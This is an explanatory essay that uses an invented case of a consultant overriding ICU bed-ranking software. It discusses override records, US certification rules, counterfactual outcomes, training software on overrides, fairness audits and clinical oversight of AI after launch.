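This case and its numbers are invented. At 2:40 a.m. a British hospital has one free, staffed ICU bed and two ward patients who need it. Mr Archer, 58, has pneumonia and needs more oxygen every hour. Mr Bell, 66, had an operation on his neck the day before. The hospital's software estimates each patient's chance of survival with and without intensive care, and ranks patients by the difference. It gives Mr Archer a 75% chance with the bed and 55% without it, a gain of 20 points. Mr Bell's figures are 92% and 88%, a gain of four points, so the software ranks Mr Archer first.

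Dr Hughes, the duty consultant, has examined both men and gives the bed to Mr Bell. She heard stridor, a harsh noise when he breathes in, which means his airway is narrowing. If it closes on the ward, he could die within minutes. His oxygen level is still normal and the chart has no field for breathing sounds, so nothing in the software's data shows the problem.

### The record, field by field

The last column of the table shows whether the American certification rule for health record software, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), includes each field in its minimum feedback data.

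| Field | Entry in the invented case | In the American minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Bed ranking 3.2, installed 1 February | Only the intervention itself |
| Inputs | Vital signs up to 2:31 a.m., blood tests from 10 p.m. | No |
| Ranking shown | 1. Archer (75% with the bed, 55% without); 2. Bell (92%, 88%) | Not expressly |
| First judgement | Bell, fairly sure; entered at 2:38, before the ranking appeared | No |
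| Final decision | Bell, at 2:49 | Yes, as "action taken" |
| Reason | Stridor since about 2 a.m., airway may close; ward nurse heard it too | Only if the user gives one |
| Time available | About 15 minutes, with another emergency call waiting | No, only the date |
| Who decided | Dr Hughes, with the nurse in charge | Yes, as "user" |
| Displaced patient | Archer; stays on the ward with hourly checks, first in line for the next bed | No |
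| Later review | Blank until reviewers have seen the case | No |

The software can fill in much of the record. Dr Hughes has to add her first judgement, her reason and the plan for Mr Archer, which might take her a minute.

The clinician enters her first judgement before the ranking appears, as the doctors in the Vienna experiment did. If she is too busy, the record should show that she skipped the question, because a first judgement filled in afterwards would be worse than a blank.

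The software must also save the data as they stood when it ranked the patients. If the result of a midnight blood test reaches Mr Archer's chart at 3:10, after Dr Hughes has decided, a reviewer who opens the chart a week later may think Dr Hughes ignored it.

Hospitals are probably most likely to leave the displaced patient out of an override record. They organise health records by patient, so a note in Mr Bell's chart can explain why he got the bed, but staff can't use it to find Mr Archer, the patient he displaced. A separate bed log, linked from both charts, would connect the two cases without putting either man's medical details in the other's file. It would also let the hospital check how long Mr Archer waited.

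The form should also ask for a reason when a doctor accepts the ranking. If only overrides require typing, a tired doctor has one more reason to accept the top-ranked patient. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, similarly recommends that clinicians document both reliance on AI and overrides, with a brief rationale for each override.

### The American rule on feedback data

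The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Under the rule in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), certified software must let users give feedback on certain alerts and recommendations, which ONC calls interventions. It must also let selected staff export that feedback, including at least the intervention, the action taken, any comment, the user's identity, the date and the location.

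An American hospital's export for the same case could therefore read "ICU bed ranking, overridden, airway risk, Dr Hughes, 14 March, Ward 6". The hospital could use this to count overrides and to see whom to ask about this one. The export does not mention Mr Archer, so the hospital could not use it to find out what happened to the patients who lost a bed.

The rule applies to the software, so a hospital can buy the feedback function and never use it. The rule also covers only evidence-based interventions, which apply published research or guidelines. A ranking that applied SOFA cut-offs from a published guideline would probably qualify, but one trained on past patients' records would count as predictive, so the software would not need a feedback function for it. While the rule was still a proposal, ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) presented feedback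 as a way to improve all decision support.

ONC has since cut other parts of the rule. In December 2025 it proposed a broad deregulation, HTI-5, and on 28 October 2026 it published a narrower final version, which takes effect on 28 December. The feedback requirement for evidence-based tools remains, renumbered as (b)(11)(ii)(B), according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

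But certified software will no longer have to describe how developers trained a predictive tool, its known limitations or how well it works on local patients. The old rule had already let developers mark some of this information, including the local results, as unavailable. The list of known limitations might have helped a reviewer work out why the software underestimated the danger Mr Bell was in.

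Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed functions will depend on contracts instead. A hospital that wanted all ten fields in the table would have had to negotiate for most of them even under the old rule.

### The result nobody sees

Two days later Mr Bell is recovering and Mr Archer has died on the ward. The record now shows that the software ranked Mr Archer first, Dr Hughes overrode it, and Mr Archer died. This result was quite likely even if she was right, though it makes the override look bad. If Mr Bell had a 92% chance of surviving with the bed and Mr Archer a 45% chance of dying without it, and the two were independent, Mr Bell would survive and Mr Archer would die 41% of the time (0.92 × 0.45).

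Dr Hughes and the software disagree only about Mr Bell's chance of surviving on the ward. She thinks it is about 60% because of the stridor.

| | Software's estimates | Dr Hughes's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Bell's chance of survival on the ward | 88% | 60% |
| Expected survivors if Mr Archer gets the bed | 0.75 + 0.88 = 1.63 | 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35 |
| Expected survivors if Mr Bell gets the bed | 0.55 + 0.92 = 1.47 | 0.55 + 0.92 = 1.47 |

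If the aim is to save the most lives, Dr Hughes was right as long as Mr Bell's chance of survival on the ward was below 72%. Nobody can observe that chance, because Mr Bell did not stay on the ward. Statisticians call the outcome of the choice not made a counterfactual.

More cases of the same kind would not show whether the software's estimate or Dr Hughes's is right. If she faced 100 such pairs and always overrode the ranking, about 147 of the 200 patients would survive, and the records would look the same whichever estimate was right. If she had followed the ranking, 163 would have survived if the software's estimate is right and 135 if hers is.

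Comparing overrides with accepted rankings does not solve the problem either, because doctors choose which rankings to override. Singh and colleagues, who want to train AI on overrides, argue that a bad outcome after an override is direct evidence against the override, but acknowledge that the patient might have ended up in hospital anyway. They call for statistical methods that compare equally ill patients. Those methods can adjust only for what is in the data. Dr Hughes overrode the ranking because of something the data did not include, so a comparison based on the software's records would match Mr Bell with neck surgery patients who were breathing normally.

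### Ways to judge the override

A hospital could ask five consultants who were off duty that night to choose which man to admit, using both men's data as of 2:40 a.m. They would not see the ranking, Dr Hughes's choice or what happened next. They would then learn about the stridor and choose again. If most switched from Mr Archer to Mr Bell, the software had lacked an important fact. If most chose Mr Bell both times, the software had probably weighed the facts badly. If most chose Mr Archer both times, the override would look doubtful.

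Five reviewers who tossed coins would all agree one time in 16, so a unanimous answer provides some evidence but a three-to-two split provides almost none. Senior doctors in the West Midlands disagreed so much about admissions that splits would probably be common. The reviewers would also rely on Dr Hughes's account of the stridor, so someone else should check it against the ward nurse's notes.

Comparing consultants can reveal more about whether overrides help than any single case can. The rota decides who is on duty, so over several years each consultant should see a similar mix of patients. If one consultant overrides 25% of rankings and another 5%, and more of the first consultant's patients survive, including those displaced by overrides, the overrides may be helping. But the first consultant may also be better at treating patients. The comparison is more convincing with many consultants,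 because their other differences are more likely to balance out.

The cleanest test would be to have a computer randomly show or hide the ranking for each decision, with the doctor deciding either way. The hospital would then compare survival with and without the ranking, counting all the patients who had competed for beds. This would show whether seeing the ranking helps, though not whether Dr Hughes was right about Mr Bell.

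Such a trial would have to be very large. If showing the ranking changed one decision in ten, and each change saved 0.12 lives on average, 100 decisions would produce 1.2 extra survivors. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that would need roughly 40,000 decisions in each group. One hospital with 600 ICU referrals a year would need more than 130 years to reach that total, even if every referral involved patients competing for the last bed. Many hospitals would have to take part, or the trial would have to use experts' ratings of each decision, as the American sepsis experiment did.

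A hospital can start with silent deployment, which is much cheaper. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses this term for running the software on current patients and logging its outputs without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. A few months of this would show how often the ranking differs from the decisions of doctors who haven't seen it, and reviewers could start with those mismatches.

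A lottery would come closest to revealing the missing result. New York's ventilator plan called for drawing lots between patients with the same priority, and comparing winners with losers would have shown how much a ventilator improved such patients' chances. Doctors could accept this only when they have no reason to prefer one patient over the other. Dr Hughes, for example, would have been right to refuse to draw lots between Mr Archer and a man whose airway was closing.

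### Training the software on overrides

Singh and colleagues treat an override as an expert preference, similar to the choices between two answers that developers use to train chatbots. They would store the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the later outcome. They consider a modification the most informative response because it suggests that the advice was nearly right and shows in which direction it was wrong.

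They sort overrides into five types, depending on why the clinician disagreed.

| Type of override | What the developer should do with it | How it might look in an ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something the system doesn't | Add the missing information to the inputs | Stridor |
| Judgement: same facts, different conclusion | Change how the model values the options | Doctor thinks a treatment is futile |
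| Workflow: the clinician agrees but can't do it now | Leave it out of the training | No porter to move the patient |
| Protocol: a local rule forbids it | Add the rule to the model | No ward transfers after 10 p.m. |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | Support the clinician | Nurse has never run the dialysis machine |

The type of override matters in Mr Bell's case. A system that treated the override as a judgement might learn to rank all neck surgery patients higher, and would then give beds to some who were breathing normally. The better response is to add a field for stridor.

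Leaving out the payment contract, their model of a preference is

P(clinician prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of B − value of A)))

where β = β₀ + β₁κ, and κ is the clinician's capability from 0 to 1. As an illustration, let β₀ be 0.5, β₁ be 2, and B be better than A by 1. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 then prefers B 91% of the time, and one with 0.2 does so 71% of the time. The system therefore learns more from the first clinician's choice.

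The system has to estimate capability from the same records. It uses its current estimate of which actions are best to predict clinicians' choices, rates clinicians as more capable when it predicts them well, and then uses those ratings to update its estimate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. If Dr Hughes often notices things that aren't in the data, her choices would be hard to predict, so the system might rate her as less capable and learn less from her. Sorting overrides by type should prevent this, but the system has to infer the type from patterns in the data. To guard against the circularity, Singh and colleagues would check the trained model against patients' outcomes, which brings back the problem of the unseen result.

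Biased overrides are a more serious danger. If experienced doctors tend to pass over patients with learning disabilities, a system that gives those doctors extra weight will learn the bias faster. The error could then go unnoticed. Once the software ranked these patients low, doctors would have no reason to override it, and few of the patients would get a bed, so there would be little evidence of how well they could do with one. The override rate would fall, and the hospital might mistake that for an improvement. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem in referrals to heart specialists and recommend tracking what a system has stopped recommending.

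The data will also be misleading if doctors accept rankings because they fear trouble for overriding them, since the system will count those acceptances as agreement. Singh and colleagues warn that a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking adds almost no information, and acceptances made out of fear would add just as little.

They developed the method for long-term conditions such as heart failure. They estimate that one clinician treating such conditions makes 10,000 to 15,000 choices in six months and often sees the results. A consultant who settled three contested ICU beds a week would make fewer than 80 in the same period, so the override records would be better used to find inputs missing from the ranking than to retrain it automatically.

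### When the best rule is bad advice

Developers could also change the advice to account for overrides. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done without it. In their model, the rule that would work best if everyone followed it may not be the best one to recommend.

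An invented example shows why. At 6 p.m. an ICU has one free bed. The evening doctor would normally give it to a patient waiting on the ward, which saves 0.20 lives on average. The best plan is to keep the bed empty until midnight and give it to the sickest new arrival, which saves 0.30. But if the midnight doctor ignores the software, the bed goes to a routine surgical patient and saves only 0.05. Keeping the bed empty is therefore worth

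0.30θ + 0.05(1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.25θ

This is more than 0.20 only if θ is above 0.6. If doctors follow half of the advice, an empty bed is worth 0.175. The evening doctor would also ignore the advice half the time, so recommending the best plan would save 0.1875 lives on average (0.5 × 0.175 + 0.5 × 0.20), which is worse than having no software. The best advice at 6 p.m. is to admit the ward patient.

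The problem disappears if people follow either all of the advice or none of it. With a 50% chance of each, recommending the best plan saves 0.25 lives on average (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20). Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in this case the best rule is also the best advice, whatever the value of θ. A hospital would therefore need to know whether the same doctor makes both decisions or a new one takes over at 8 p.m. It could check this in the field that shows who decided.

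The model treats overrides as chance events, but Dr Hughes had a reason for hers. Software that treated her as unreliable would be planning around the person with the better information. The model also assumes that doctors either follow the advice or ignore it, while the sepsis doctors often adapted it. A doctor who sees "admit the ward patient" would reasonably assume that the software rated this as the best plan. If it was the best plan only because a colleague would probably ignore the next recommendation, the hospital should tell her.

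### Who should read it

A fairness audit needs the override record, including its data on displaced patients. In another invented example, the software ranks 1,000 patients first over several years, 300 of them from poor neighbourhoods. Doctors override the ranking and displace 65 patients: 30 of those 300 (10%) and 35 of the other 700 (5%). The overall override rate of 6.5% would not cause concern on its own, but poor patients lose the bed twice as often as the others. The doctors may be biased, or the software may overestimate how much poor patients would benefit. A blinded review of the 65 cases could help to distinguish between these explanations.

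The record can also be used against Dr Hughes. After Mr Archer's death, a manager might ask her to explain the override, though nobody would have asked for an explanation if she had followed the ranking and Mr Bell had died. The next time she is unsure, she may admit the patient ranked first. An experienced doctor might also learn which reasons never lead to questions and give those instead of the real ones, which would make the record less truthful and less useful.

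The privacy rule in the bill before the U.S. Senate would give some protection to a doctor who overrides the AI. Hiding doctors' names from everyone would go too far, because reviewers sometimes need to ask a doctor what she saw. A small clinical review group could read the full record. Fairness auditors would need patients' characteristics but could use a code for each doctor. Developers could work without any names, and managers need only quarterly totals.

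Mr Archer's family has a claim too. The hospital should be able to tell them that the software ranked him first and that a consultant decided otherwise. But a full explanation would reveal another patient's medical condition, so the family might have to accept being told that "another patient was in more immediate danger", along with an independent review.

These protections can't fully remove the fear, because a court could still order the hospital to hand over the record. The record might also be Dr Hughes's best defence, since it would show that she wrote down the stridor before anyone knew how either man would do.

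### Oversight after launch

A hospital can learn from override records only if someone reads them. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review or state how many of the systems, if any, were in ICUs.

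Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live, but the review can't establish that. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch, and may not think a monthly review meeting worth mentioning. Even if the 12 deployments were a random sample and were fully reported, finding no formal oversight among them would be compatible with up to about 22% of all deployments having it.

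Other evidence suggests that hospitals do monitor AI, but inconsistently. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practice change. Monitoring a model's accuracy is also different from asking why doctors reject its advice.

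*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* found that deployments in Britain's National Health Service often lacked a clear way to resolve disagreements between clinicians and AI, and set few criteria in advance for switching a system off. If Dr Hughes's hospital had the same gaps, her note about the stridor could sit in the log while the software kept ranking patients without taking their breathing into account.
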